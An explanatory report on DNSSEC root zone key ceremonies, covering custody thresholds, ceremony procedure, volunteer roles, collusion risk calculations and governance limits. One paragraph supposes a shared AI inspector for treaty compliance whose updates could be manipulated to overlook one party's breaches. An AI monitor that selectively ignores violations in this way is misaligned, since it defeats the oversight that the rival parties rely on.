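# DNSSEC root key ceremonies and the IANA stewardship transition as multi-party custody

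## The DNS root, its signing keys and the question of shared custody

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates readable names, such as www.example.org, into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. The names form a tree, and the file at the top is the root zone. For each top-level domain, such as .com, .fr or .edu, the root zone lists the servers that hold the next level down, and it contains little else. Maintaining the root zone is one of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. According to IANA's *Root Zone Management*, the work consists of assigning a manager to each top-level domain, recording the technical details of each delegation and publishing a registry of related information.

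The root zone has carried digital signatures since July 2010, and a computer that checks them can tell whether someone has forged or altered the data. These signatures all depend on a single master key, which nobody can use alone. Employees of the key's operator and outside volunteers meet about every three months to use it in a scripted, filmed ceremony.

### The chain of trust

When someone types www.example.org into a browser, their computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names on behalf of users. A resolver that has just started up has no information about .org, so its operator supplies a "root hints" file listing the names and addresses of the root servers, which IANA publishes among its *Root Files*. The resolver queries one of these servers, which doesn't have the address for www.example.org but returns a list of the servers for .org. One of those returns a list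 of the servers for example.org, and a server on that list returns the address. The resolver stores these answers temporarily, so most lookups skip the upper steps.

The engineers who designed this exchange in the 1980s included no strong way to prove that an answer is genuine. An attacker who gets a false answer to the resolver before the true one arrives can send a bank's customers to the wrong machine. The DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add signatures that let software verify where DNS data came from and that nobody has changed it in transit, according to ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), which governs the handling of the master key. DNSSEC also makes it possible to prove that a name does not exist. Otherwise, an attacker could make a real domain seem to vanish by forging a "no such name" reply. A fraudulent website can still have valid signatures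 because, as ICANN states, DNSSEC provides no way to determine the legal entity behind a domain name.

A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Combining the private key with a piece of data produces a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data. If a single character of the data changes, the check fails. *Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) explains that working out the private key from the public one is possible in principle but infeasible, because no attacker can assemble enough computing power and time to try every possibility. Operators replace their keys because a key that stays in service for decades gives an attacker decades to try.

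A resolver cannot tell from a signature alone whether a public key belongs to example.org or to an impostor. DNSSEC solves this by having each zone's operator vouch for the key of the zone below. The operator of example.org sends the operator of .org a hash of its key, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. The .org operator publishes the hash in a delegation signer (DS) record and signs the record. The root zone, in turn, contains a hash of .org's key, signed with the root's key. A resolver can therefore start with the root's key, use it to verify the hash of .org's key, use .org's key to verify the hash of example.org's key, and use example.org's key to verify the address. This sequence is called the chain of trust. If the operator of one zone along the path has not signed it, the chain stops there and the names below are unprotected.

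The DNS root has no parent zone to authenticate its key. A resolver that checks signatures, called a validating resolver, must therefore hold the public half of the root's master key in its own configuration before it verifies anything. This stored key is the trust anchor. *DNSSEC Trust Anchor Publication for the Root Zone*, the current technical specification from the RFC Editor, states, "The reason for trusting a trust anchor is outside the DNSSEC protocol." Signatures extend trust from the root to a domain, but trust in the root key itself has to come from what people know about how its guardians behave. The key ceremonies exist to give people that knowledge.

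### Two keys at the root

The root's master key, called the key signing key (KSK), signs only the set of public keys that the root zone publishes. Its working key, the zone signing key (ZSK), signs everything else in the zone. A resolver uses its trust anchor to verify the key set, then uses the ZSK from that set to verify the fingerprint for .org.

A single key could sign both the root zone's data and its keys, but the root uses a zone signing key (ZSK) for the data and a key signing key (KSK) for the keys. Duane Wessels, a fellow at Verisign, the American company that holds the ZSK, explains the division in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*. Verisign needs the ZSK whenever the zone's data changes, so that key has to stay close to daily operations, while the KSK is used only when the keys change. Verisign replaces the ZSK every three months,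 which is easy because it takes only a fresh signature from the KSK. Replacing the KSK is harder because every validating resolver in the world has to obtain a new trust anchor. That has happened twice, in October 2018 and on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

The key-signing key (KSK), which is hard to replace, can therefore stay switched off nearly all the time. It is stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the private key and never connect to a network. If a thief stole the zone-signing key (ZSK), the KSK's operator could sign a replacement, but there is no higher key that could sign a replacement for a stolen KSK.

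Splitting the two keys is common in signed zones. Wessels notes in CircleID that the root is unusual because a different organisation operates each key.

### Who does what

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, is responsible for the IANA functions. It contracts the naming functions to an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which works with ICANN's staff and in ICANN's buildings. As root zone manager, PTI receives and checks requests to change the zone. As KSK operator, it generates and guards the master key and signs the key set. Verisign edits and distributes the root zone as root zone maintainer, and also signs the zone with the ZSK. Twelve organisations run the root servers, which answer under thirteen names. These organisations serve the zone file as they receive it and have no part in making policy or modifying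 data. Operators of validating resolvers, whom ICANN calls relying parties, must obtain the right trust anchor and keep it current.

When the manager of .fr wants to replace one of the domain's servers, for example, the manager files a request online, and staff follow the steps in IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013). They check that the request is complete, run technical tests, ask the domain's registered contacts to agree, and review the request against any special obligations and regulatory requirements. A request to transfer control of the domain goes through a separate, more extensive assessment. Staff then repeat the technical tests in case something has broken in the meantime. Verisign enters the change, signs the new version of the zone and sends it to the root server operators.

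The holders of the master key are not part of that sequence. Many of them are volunteers from outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign, whom ICANN calls trusted community representatives. There are 21 representatives, in three groups of seven, according to ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023). Two of the groups are crypto officers, with one group for each site where PTI keeps the key. Each officer has a physical key to a box that contains a credential for switching on an HSM. The third group holds shares of another key, which decrypts the backups of the KSK.

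Their power rests on a threshold, or m-of-n, rule, under which at least m of the n holders must take part before an action is possible. A group of m − 1 dishonest holders cannot act without help, and a group of n − m + 1 can block everyone else by staying away. To activate an HSM, PTI needs three of the seven crypto officers at a site, so two cannot do it and five can prevent it. To rebuild the key that decrypts the backups, PTI needs five of the seven share holders, so four cannot do it and the loss of three shares would make recovery impossible. Raising m makes conspiracy harder but increases the risk that death, illness or cancelled flights will leave too few holders to act. The three-person threshold applies to work that has to happen every quarter, and the five-person threshold to an emergency that may never happen. The 2025 practice statement also applies the five-of-seven rule to the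 "domain key", which is used to move keys securely between HSMs. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) does not include the domain key among its thresholds.

Journalists have described the groups of seven as seven people who control the internet. ICANN answers that around fifty people are directly involved and that each ceremony needs at least a dozen. More importantly, ICANN's staff carry out the signing, and the volunteers never handle the key material. *Signing the root in public* (2025), a crypto officer's post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes the volunteer's job as watching the procedure and unlocking a box.

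The volunteers who guard the KSK also do not decide what the root zone contains, and they do not see its entries when they meet. PTI uses the KSK only to sign sets of keys for the coming quarter. If PTI wrongly approved a transfer of .fr to an impostor next week, Verisign would sign the new entry with a ZSK that the last ceremony had already endorsed, and every validating resolver would accept it as authentic. The crypto officers could boycott the next ceremony, but this would withhold signatures from the whole key set and eventually break validation for every signed domain, including .fr.

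A thief with a copy of the KSK could not change the real root zone. The thief could sign a counterfeit key set and use it to build a counterfeit zone, but would still have to get the forged answers to resolvers. Custody of the KSK guards against this kind of substitution, but not against bad decisions made through the proper process.

### Four powers

Any system that distributes signed data or software involves four powers: proposing a change, approving it, signing it, and accepting it at the receiving end. At the DNS root, who holds these powers depends on whether the change is to the zone's entries or its keys.

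| Power | Entries in the root zone | The root's key set |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Managers of top-level domains | Verisign for a new ZSK, PTI for a new KSK |
| Approving | PTI | PTI, with witnesses at the ceremony |
| Signing | Verisign, with the ZSK | PTI, with the KSK, once three crypto officers have opened their boxes |
| Accepting | Operators of validating resolvers | Operators of validating resolvers |

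Outsiders share custody in only one of these places, the signing of the key set. PTI appears in both columns because it approves entries and also operates the KSK. The safeguard separates people more than organisations. ICANN allows each trusted person only one trusted role, bars anyone involved in access to the KSK from involvement in access to the ZSK, and bars auditors from both. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend the practice statement, and it alone decides which amendments are important enough to announce in advance. The committee invites proposals from the wider community, but holding a physical key does not give a volunteer a seat on it.

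In 2008 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that oversaw the root until 2016, circulated charts of other possible ways to sign it. *Proposed Process Flow No. 3* gave the master key to a separate "root key operator". *Proposed Process Flow No. 4* gave both keys, along with the editing of the zone, to the IANA operator, and *Proposed Process Flow No. 5* gave both keys to the root zone maintainer. In all three, an "administrator" outside the organisation that holds the master key authorises changes to the zone and updates to the keys. NTIA evidently treated approving and signing as separate matters.

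Accepting is the easiest of the four powers to overlook, because those who hold it seldom exercise it deliberately. A resolver's operator chooses the trust anchor and could in principle remove or replace it, but in practice software usually makes the choice. Vendors ship new anchors with their regular updates, and many resolvers automatically trust a new KSK after it has appeared in the root zone under the old key's signature for a set period. For the latest key, that period was 30 days. PTI published the key on 11 January 2025, and IANA expected resolvers to trust it from 10 February. An operator who rejected it could not have validated root data after 11 October 2026. An operator who refuses alone mostly harms its own users. PTI could hardly go ahead if a large share of the world's operators refused together, but they would have to coordinate to do so.

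The same four powers also matter for a problem that no working system yet addresses. Suppose rival states or AI companies agree to limits on what they build, but none will admit a competitor's human inspectors, who would learn far more than whether the rules had been broken. They might instead admit a shared AI inspector that examines each party's facilities or models and reports only breaches of the agreed rules. The inspector would need updates to fix its errors and keep up with new ways of hiding things. But an update could also teach it to overlook one party's concealed data centre or to classify another's ordinary work as a breach, so whoever controlled the updates would control what counted as a violation, even if the text of the agreement never changed. A natural remedy is to require several rivals to use their keys before an update takes effect, as in the root ceremonies. However,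 the ceremonies spread the power to sign, while the rivals would be quarrelling over the power to approve. Approval is also harder for an AI model than for a root zone entry, because the manager of .fr can read its own entry and see at once whether it is right, while no party can yet read a model's parameters and be sure what the model will ignore.

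## How a root key ceremony works

PTI surrounds the root's master key with a series of physical barriers and gives different people the means to open each one. On 12 November 2026 those people met in Culpeper, Virginia, to sign the zone signing key (ZSK) that Verisign will use in the first quarter of 2027. The agenda in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* allowed four and a half hours, with the following day in reserve. Judging by the time stamps on the published log files, staff began logging the hardware security module (HSM) about 50 minutes after the scheduled start. They started the signing program at 19:25 UTC and ran it four times in roughly a quarter of an hour.

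During the rest of a ceremony, participants get access to the key, check what it is about to sign and put everything back. Staff write a new script for each ceremony, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists the steps that every script must contain. According to slides by Ondřej Filip, a Czech crypto officer, the 45th ceremony, in May 2022, involved 14 people, lasted six hours and had a script of more than fifty pages. Olaf Kolkman, who had been a crypto officer at Culpeper for several years, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (2017).

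### Who has to be there

| Role | How many must take part | What they control or do | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Performs most of the script; holds the guard key to the deposit boxes | Staff |
| Internal witness | 1 | Checks the administrator against the script and records any departure from it | Staff |
| Safe controller, equipment safe | 1 of 2 | Knows the combination of the safe that contains the HSMs | Staff |
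| Safe controller, credentials safe | 1 of 2 | Knows the combination of the safe that contains the deposit boxes | Staff |
| Crypto officer | 3 of 7 | Holds the key to one deposit box | Volunteers |
| Recovery key share holder | None for ordinary signing; 5 of 7 to rebuild the backup key | Keeps one share of the key that decrypts the backups | Volunteers |

Under ICANN's 2025 practice statement, using the key requires at least seven trusted people in four roles: one administrator, one internal witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers. Four of the seven are staff. ICANN's estimate of the risk of collusion starts from groups like this one.

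IANA's procedure requires nine people for a signing: the original seven, a second internal witness, and a system administrator who looks after the cameras, door controls and computers. IANA's 2018 *Key Ceremony Roles* lists thirteen, adding a second administrator, a member of the team that manages the key, an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign. The barriers will not open without the original seven. The others satisfy the occupancy rules, fix equipment or watch.

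PTI also limits how many of these means one person can collect. Nobody may know the combinations of both safes. A safe controller may serve at only one site, but administrators and internal witnesses may work at both. When a controller leaves, a colleague or successor sets a new combination. *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010) described the administrator and the safe controllers two months before the signed root went into service, and the staff roles have changed little since.

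### Getting to the key

PTI calls its barriers tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 are the areas between the outside world and the ceremony room, which is tier 4. Tier 5 is a cage that opens only from the ceremony room. Tier 6 is the two safes inside the cage, and tier 7 is the HSMs and deposit boxes inside the safes.

An administrator or internal witness can pass the first three tiers alone, but needs another authorised person to enter the ceremony room or remain in it. When that pair goes into the cage, a second pair must therefore stay in the room outside. Safe controllers and crypto officers may not enter any of these areas unescorted. The people who can reach the safes do not know the combinations, so they have to escort in someone who does. Most visitors never go as far as the safes. APNIC's account of Culpeper describes staff working in an inner secure zone while the others witness.

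After a controller opens the credentials safe, each crypto officer goes to a separate deposit box. Each box needs two keys, the officer's own and the administrator's guard key. ICANN also requires three crypto officers to be present before anyone opens a box. The box holds the officer's smart cards, the credentials that switch on an HSM, in a numbered tamper-evident bag. Opening the bag visibly damages it, and the number lets the officer tell whether someone has replaced it. Staff carry the HSM from the equipment safe to the ceremony room, along with the cards.

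### Checking the computer and the request

The computer that drives the HSM is not connected to any network. It runs an operating system that IANA publishes as a downloadable image with its hash, so anyone can confirm that the two match. Staff check the hashes of their software by hand to make sure nobody has altered it. A matching hash does not rule out a flaw that was already in the published software, so PTI has outside reviewers examine the critical parts of its signing program.

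An isolated computer cannot get the time from a network, so before the ceremony the administrator sets its clock and the wall clock by hand, using a reliable source. ICANN requires both clocks to be accurate to within three minutes. The times in the ceremony records come from these clocks.

The crypto officers' cards now go into the HSM one at a time, and after the third card the HSM can sign. At least three crypto officers must stay while the HSM is active.

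The file to be signed at the ceremony is called the key signing request. Verisign generates it a month or two beforehand, according to CircleID's article, and it contains the public keys that the root zone will publish during the coming quarter. Staff store the file until the day of the ceremony, then carry it to the signing computer on removable media.

An HSM cannot judge whose keys are in the file. An attacker who replaced Verisign's request with another one, containing the attacker's own key, could obtain the master key's endorsement without stealing anything, and every lock in the building would have worked perfectly. PTI therefore checks the request in several ways:

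- Verisign signs each proposed set of keys with the active ZSK, which proves that it possesses the private half. The signing program tests this automatically.
- Before the ceremony, staff compute a hash of the request and confirm it with Verisign over a separate channel, such as a telephone call.
- During the ceremony, a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads the hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. The procedure also accepts an automatic check that links the new request to the previous one.

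These tests show that the request came from Verisign and arrived intact, but the volunteers have no way to check whether Verisign has kept its own private key safe.

The HSM then produces the signatures, and the signing program verifies them. Staff copy the result, called the signed key response, to portable media for return to Verisign, which tests the signatures again against the published trust anchor. The HSM can be deactivated with three crypto officers' cards, preferably cards that were not used to activate it, or by shutting the system down.

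Nobody may leave until the equipment and cards are back in the safes, in newly signed and sealed bags. The witnesses attest that the ceremony followed the procedure, and the annotated script becomes part of the public record. Staff keep the audit data on site for at least a year and in an archive for at least ten more.

If something goes wrong, such as a failed card or a jammed lock, the ceremony administrator consults the internal witness, who is also a staff member, and then alone decides what to do. The crypto officers can refuse to continue, since they have no contractual duty to PTI, but the procedure gives them no formal say in the decision.

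### Why the PIN is public

Activating an HSM can require a PIN as well as the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which anyone can read online, sets the PIN to 11223344 for every card.

The PIN does not need to be secret, because anyone in a position to type it already has three officers' cards and an HSM, and has got past every control that matters. A bank card needs a secret PIN because its owner carries it around, and a thief who gets hold of it may then have only the PIN left to overcome. Crypto officers do not carry their cards, which stay in numbered bags, in locked boxes, in a safe, in a cage, under cameras. A secret PIN would also create a risk, because an officer might use it once a year or less and could easily forget it.

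The public PIN also means that PTI can use the key without the crypto officers. If each officer knew a secret PIN, PTI would need three of them. In a description published by the Internet Society (2015), a crypto officer said that in an emergency staff would drill open the deposit boxes, rip the bags and use the cards themselves. This is why the cards and the HSM are kept in the same building. The current policy still requires each site to store everything needed to activate an HSM, and it requires emergency procedures for a ceremony that too few volunteers can attend.

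The three-of-seven rule is weaker than it looks because the HSM counts cards but cannot identify the people who insert them. Five absent officers can normally stop a ceremony, but only if staff don't drill open the boxes that hold the cards. The officers provide evidence by checking that their boxes and bags are intact, which lets them tell the rest of the world that nobody has used their cards since the last check. This matters because theft of the master key would do most harm if it went unnoticed. If an officer misses a year of ceremonies, their cards go unchecked for that year.

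### What the key signs

The key signing key (KSK) does not endorse the ZSK once for the whole quarter. PTI divides each quarter into nine ten-day slots and signs a separate set of public keys for each. Every signature is valid for 21 days. If a quarter has more than 90 days, the last slot stretches to cover the difference. The first quarter of 2027 has exactly 90, so the ordinary pattern gives these dates:

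| Slot | Period in 2027 | Signature expires | ZSKs in the key set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10 January | 22 January | Previous and current |
| 2 | 11–20 January | 1 February | Current |
| 3–8 | Six slots, 21 January–21 March | 11 February–2 April | Current |
| 9 | 22–31 March | 12 April | Current and next |

Each signature lasts eleven days longer than its slot, which gives Verisign extra time if it is late publishing the next set. The first and last slots contain an extra ZSK because resolvers may store the key set for up to 48 hours. Resolvers need the new key before they receive data signed with it, and they need the old key for a while after Verisign stops using it.

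Using short-lived signatures, rather than signing one set that lasts until April, limits how long a thief can use a stolen ZSK. If a thief copies the ZSK in January and Verisign replaces it the next day, the thief can still show resolvers the old key set, and they will accept it until its signature expires. That takes at most 21 days, unless the thief has also obtained the signed sets for later slots, which Verisign already holds. ICANN classifies signatures for future key sets as confidential, presumably for this reason.

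Two further limits determine when a ceremony can take place. PTI has to hold it at least 33 days before the quarter begins, and no signature may expire more than 180 days after PTI makes it. For a quarter starting on 1 January 2027, the first limit sets a deadline of 29 November. The last signature expires on 12 April, so the earliest possible date is 180 days before that, 14 October. Ceremony 63 fell inside that window, 50 days before the quarter. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that PTI signed the keys for the first quarter of 2022 on 14 October 2021, the first day allowed.

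The 33-day figure makes sense in light of the worst possible ceremony, in which staff open the safes and find that the KSK no longer works anywhere. Verisign would still have signatures for at least another 33 days. That is just long enough for PTI to meet its commitments to produce a replacement within 48 hours and give operators of validating resolvers at least 30 days to install it.

One run of the signing program ordinarily covers a quarter. The November 2026 ceremony needed four because PTI had changed the KSK a month earlier. According to the labels on the logs, one run was for moving to the next phase of the replacement, one for staying in the current phase and two for backing out. PTI and Verisign can therefore switch plans during the quarter without reassembling everyone.

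### Two sites and the backups

PTI alternates ceremonies between Culpeper, near Washington, and El Segundo, near Los Angeles. Each site has the same kinds of barrier, along with spare equipment and its own copy of the key, so PTI could continue at one if it lost the other. After a disaster, PTI aims to restore essential operations within 48 hours and recover fully within a week. The distance between the sites protects against fires and earthquakes, but less against legal compulsion, since both are in the United States and California law governs the practice statement.

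PTI's HSMs come from two product lines, the older Keypers and the newer Thales Luna devices. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) identifies the model PTI deployed for the latest KSK as the Luna G7. IANA's policy requires every HSM to meet either level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the older US federal standard for cryptographic modules, or level 3 of its successor, FIPS 140-3. A module still under review for FIPS 140-3 also qualifies.

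Staff track each device from purchase to destruction. They buy critical hardware directly from the manufacturer, which ships it in tamper-evident packaging. Before accepting a module, they check its serial number and bag number against details the manufacturer sends separately. At the end of a module's life, they erase it and may destroy it. PTI destroyed four modules in 2026, two at Culpeper in April and two at El Segundo in August. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* both include certificates stating that the critical components were destroyed.

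PTI keeps encrypted copies of the KSK in case the HSMs fail. When it generates a key, it makes two copies for each site, on smart cards for the Keyper HSMs or on backup HSMs for the Luna devices. It must not put the key into service until the copies are in their safes. If the couriers lose track of a copy on the way, PTI must treat the key as compromised and never use it.

The storage master key decrypts Keyper backups and is split among the seven recovery key share holders. Each holder keeps a share on a card in a tamper-evident bag, in a bank deposit box or similar place near home rather than with PTI, and must prove possession of it once a year. Luna devices use a "domain key" instead, and ICANN allows either share holders or crypto officers to hold its shares.

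Here the volunteers have much more real power than the crypto officers do, because the staff cannot get their shares, even by drilling a lock. Five share holders who conspired would have a decryption key but not the encrypted copies, which are in the equipment safes. Getting one out takes an administrator, an internal witness and a safe controller. The staff have the copies but cannot decrypt them without the share holders. PTI needs the share holders only when the HSMs that already contain the necessary keys have failed, so this stronger form of shared custody is not used in an ordinary quarter.

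### Choosing the volunteers

Any outsider can submit a statement of interest in becoming a trusted community representative (TCR). According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, these statements are considered when a place opens. Candidates must pass a background check covering employment, references, education and, where national law allows, finances. ICANN repeats such checks at least every five years.

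ICANN appoints the representatives who observe it, though it chooses them from outside the organisation. *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (NicNames, 2025) reported that ICANN named eight new representatives from four continents in November 2025. IANA's list in late 2026 also includes twelve people in reserve.

| Group | Countries listed beside the current holders |
|---|---|
| Crypto officers, Culpeper | Australia, Chile, Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, United States, Zimbabwe |
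| Crypto officers, El Segundo | Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, Philippines, Sweden, Tanzania |
| Recovery key share holders | China, Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago, United States (two) |

The 21 come from 17 countries. Any three officers at Culpeper must include at least two from outside the United States, and any five share holders must include at least three. Dmitry Burkov of Russia was a crypto officer at El Segundo from 2010 to 2023, and Jiankang Yao of China has held a recovery share since 2010. None of them represents a government. IANA describes them as members of the technical internet community, and neither the Chinese nor the US government chose anyone on the list. Their range of nationalities makes it harder for one country to pressure enough of them at once, but it does not give each country a representative it trusts.

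ICANN's practice statement provides for limited terms, but the limits have allowed long ones. Four of the current 21, including Yao, have served since 2010, while fourteen, including the entire Culpeper group, started in 2022 or later.

Replacing a crypto officer takes a small ceremony. The departing officer opens the box with the administrator, and the departing and new officers inspect the contents. Staff change the lock or assign another box, and the new officer tests two new keys. If an officer has lost the key, staff force the box open in front of an internal witness and fit a new lock.

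Recovery shares can be transferred at any convenient location, provided that an administrator and an internal witness attend. Losing contact with a share holder is harder to deal with. Dan Kaminsky, the American security researcher who held the seventh share, died in 2021, and IANA lists no successor before 2022. The 2022 procedure suggests that each holder name an emergency contact. Staff must try to recover a missing holder's cards, and should treat the share as compromised if they cannot show that the cards were safe throughout.

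### What outsiders can check

IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live. People can also apply to watch in person, and journalists sometimes do, but space is limited and people with a formal role get priority. For the November 2025 ceremony, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* asked observers to apply at least 45 days ahead and to pay for their own travel to Culpeper. It also recommended reading the draft script beforehand, which helps observers notice any departure from it.

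After a ceremony, IANA publishes the records. For the November 2026 ceremony, these include the proposed and annotated scripts, footage from three audit cameras, the operating system images, and the logs of the signing program, the computer and the HSM. IANA also publishes records of smaller events. Staff serviced the two safes the day before the April 2026 ceremony, and IANA posted a script and footage for each.

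A viewer can follow the administrator line by line, check the hash of the operating system image and compare the plan with what happened. It is harder to tell from the footage whether a bag has a tiny cut or whether the device on the table is the one that left the factory, so the public depends on the people in the room for those checks. It also depends on them for what happens between ceremonies, when there is no broadcast. PTI logs and films access to its sites all year, but ICANN treats audit trails and details of its security measures as confidential, except for what it chooses to release.

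Each year, an accounting firm audits the physical environment, the handling of the keys throughout their lives, and the accuracy of PTI's disclosures about its practices. This audit, known as SOC 3, produces a public report. The firm must be independent of PTI, ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's own auditor, and PTI pays for the audit. IANA (2026) announced that the audit for the period ending 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception.

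In an audit, an exception is a control that failed the auditor's test, while at a ceremony it is any departure from the script, which the internal witness records as it occurs. A ceremony can therefore have several exceptions in a year when the audit has none. The sixteen clean results include 2020, when the pandemic forced PTI to depart from its usual arrangements. They are good evidence that PTI follows its rules, including those for emergencies. It is not the auditor's job to judge whether the rules are strict enough.

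## How many people would have to collude, and what the estimate leaves out

Using the root's master key takes at least four members of staff and three crypto officers. In its 2025 practice statement, ICANN assumes that 5% of trusted people are dishonest and puts the chance of finding a complete group of insiders who would collude to misuse the key below one in a million. It made the same claim in 2020. ICANN does not show its calculation or explain why it chose 5%, but the estimate is easy to reproduce.

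### Reproducing the figure

Suppose each trusted person is dishonest with probability p, independently of everyone else. The chance that exactly k people out of n are dishonest is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n. With p = 0.05 and seven crypto officers at a site, the chance of no dishonest officers is 0.6983, of exactly one 0.2573, and of exactly two 0.0406. A conspiracy falls short in all of those cases. The chance of three or more is what remains, 0.0038, or about 1 in 266.

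The conspirators also need one dishonest person in each of the four staff roles. If two people can fill a role, the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. The chance that this is true of all four roles is 0.0975⁴, about 0.00009. Multiplying this by 0.0038 gives 3.4 in ten million, about a third of ICANN's limit.

The result depends on the number of staff. IANA's 2022 procedure fixes the number of controllers at two per safe. It requires at least two administrators and two witnesses but prefers four of each, sets no maximum and lets them work at both sites. Extra staff make it easier to hold a ceremony when someone is ill, but they also give conspirators more people to recruit. The chance that at least one administrator is dishonest rises from 0.0975 with two administrators to 0.1855 with four.

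| Assumption | Chance of a complete group, per million |
|---|---|
| Two administrators and two witnesses, one site | 0.34 |
| The same staff, at either site | 0.68 |
| Four administrators and four witnesses, one site | 1.2 |
| The same staff, at either site | 2.5 |
| Two people in each role, one site, but nine conspirators needed | 0.0008 |

The last row adds the second witness and the system administrator who satisfy the occupancy rules. It's unclear whether conspirators would need them. System administrators hold the codes that program the door controls, so a dishonest one might be able to switch those rules off.

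ICANN's claim therefore holds under some reasonable assumptions and narrowly fails under others. The 5% dishonesty rate affects the result much more than the staff numbers do. Because a conspiracy needs seven people, raising the rate to 10% multiplies the first result by about a hundred, to 33 in a million. Lowering it to 1% gives about five in a trillion.

The same method works for the recovery route. The chance that at least five of the seven share holders are dishonest is six in a million, which is above ICANN's limit. But the holders would also need an administrator, a witness and a safe controller to get them an encrypted copy of the key. With two people in each of those roles, the combined chance is about 5.6 in a billion.

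ICANN left the sentence with the one-in-a-million estimate unchanged when it added the domain key for its newer HSMs. The rules allow crypto officers to hold the shares of that key. If they do, the same people can both activate and restore an HSM, so conspirators no longer have to come from two separate groups.

### When people fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', which is hard to believe of the staff. The administrators, witnesses and safe controllers all answer to ICANN or PTI, and a senior manager could put pressure on several of them at once. If they act together, the four staff barriers fail and only the officers' probability of 0.0038 remains. Even a 1% chance of this would put the risk at 38 in a million, more than a hundred times the original estimate.

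Some causes could reach the officers as well. Let c be the chance of an event that turns everyone. The total risk is then

c + (1 − c) × 0.00000034

If c, the chance of an event that makes everyone collude, is 1%, the total chance of collusion is also about 1%, nearly 30,000 times the original estimate. Independent conspiracies would be the larger danger only if c were below about one in three million, and nobody can know a political or criminal risk that precisely. Even if the event made each person only 50% likely to cooperate, a complete group would form about a quarter of the time. A 1% chance of such an event would still create a risk about 7,000 times the original estimate.

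Honest people may also cooperate. An employee may obey a court order, and an officer may hand over a key to protect a relative. Both sites are under US jurisdiction, and one company, Equinix, houses both, according to ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023. A commentator on CircleID complained of pervasive American influence over the signing of the root, because ICANN and Verisign would handle the keys and the US government would still authorise changes. The commentator doubted, though, that a more open discussion would have produced a serious alternative.

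The crypto officers are the best protection against a common cause because they have different employers and mostly live in different countries. However, the calculation assumes that their consent is needed. If the staff are willing to drill open the officers' boxes, the factor of 0.0038 no longer applies and the result is 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000. If the staff are also acting together, none of the barriers in the calculation remain.

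In some ways ICANN's method overstates the danger. It assumes that dishonest people will find each other and agree on a plan, but anyone who approaches a colleague risks being reported to management. It also leaves out the cameras, and the alarms that notify management when someone moves around a site outside ceremony hours. These precautions make a small private conspiracy less likely than ICANN estimates, but they offer much less protection if management is part of it.

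### Powers outside the threshold

Some people could defeat the ceremonies without recruiting any keyholders. The most important are the members of the Policy Management Authority, the committee that approves the rules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority Charter* (2025) gives one vote each to the chair, the head of PTI and the heads of six ICANN departments, including legal, technology and stakeholder engagement. Crypto officers and share holders have no vote. A decision needs 75% of the eight votes, so the six department heads could pass an amendment without PTI or the chair, although a single objection forces further discussion first.

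The public has a limited say in changes to these rules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Document Management Procedure* (2025) recommends public review of significant changes to the practice statement, but doesn't strictly require it. The committee may skip the review if it needs to prevent a security breach. Other documents, including the policy that also contains the three-of-seven rule, normally get no public review. Amendments take effect as soon as IANA publishes them. After a disaster, PTI's management can approve temporary departures from the controls if it limits them to what signing requires, documents them and tells people.

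The committee could not quietly reduce the threshold to two officers, though. The HSMs enforce the number of cards, and IANA's procedure calls for all seven officers when staff initialise a new module. The officers would notice the change and could refuse to take part. The committee has more freedom over rules that the hardware doesn't enforce, such as who may serve as an officer, how staff handle emergencies and what IANA publishes.

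IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) covers the signing program, the web service that exchanges files with Verisign and the operating system used in ceremonies. A malicious developer could try to make the signing program sign an extra set of keys during an ordinary ceremony, even with three honest officers watching. The extra signature would have to leave the isolated computer hidden among the files that staff copy. Outside review of the software makes such an attack difficult, but the officers could not detect one by watching.

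People who rely on the root key also have to trust the HSM's manufacturer. If a device generated predictable random numbers, its maker could work out any key created on it. Federal certification might catch such a flaw, but PTI's delivery checks would not. An outsider who found a way to calculate the private key from the public one would need no accomplices.

Verisign guards the zone signing key (ZSK) under its own rules, and IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a separate practice statement for the key, dating from 2018. A thief with the ZSK could forge an entry for .fr without involving a crypto officer. The PTI and Verisign employees who edit the zone could insert a false entry through the normal process, although anyone comparing successive versions of the public file could see the change. Either route looks easier for redirecting a top-level domain than recruiting seven people at a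 key site.

### What the auditor tests

A SOC 3 audit asks whether an organisation's controls are good enough, in design and in operation, to meet its own commitments. ICANN's management first asserts that they are, and the accounting firm gathers evidence and gives an opinion on that assertion. According to IANA's *Audit Programs*, the audit of the master key covers three matters:

- security, meaning protection against unauthorised access;
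- availability, meaning that the system works when needed;
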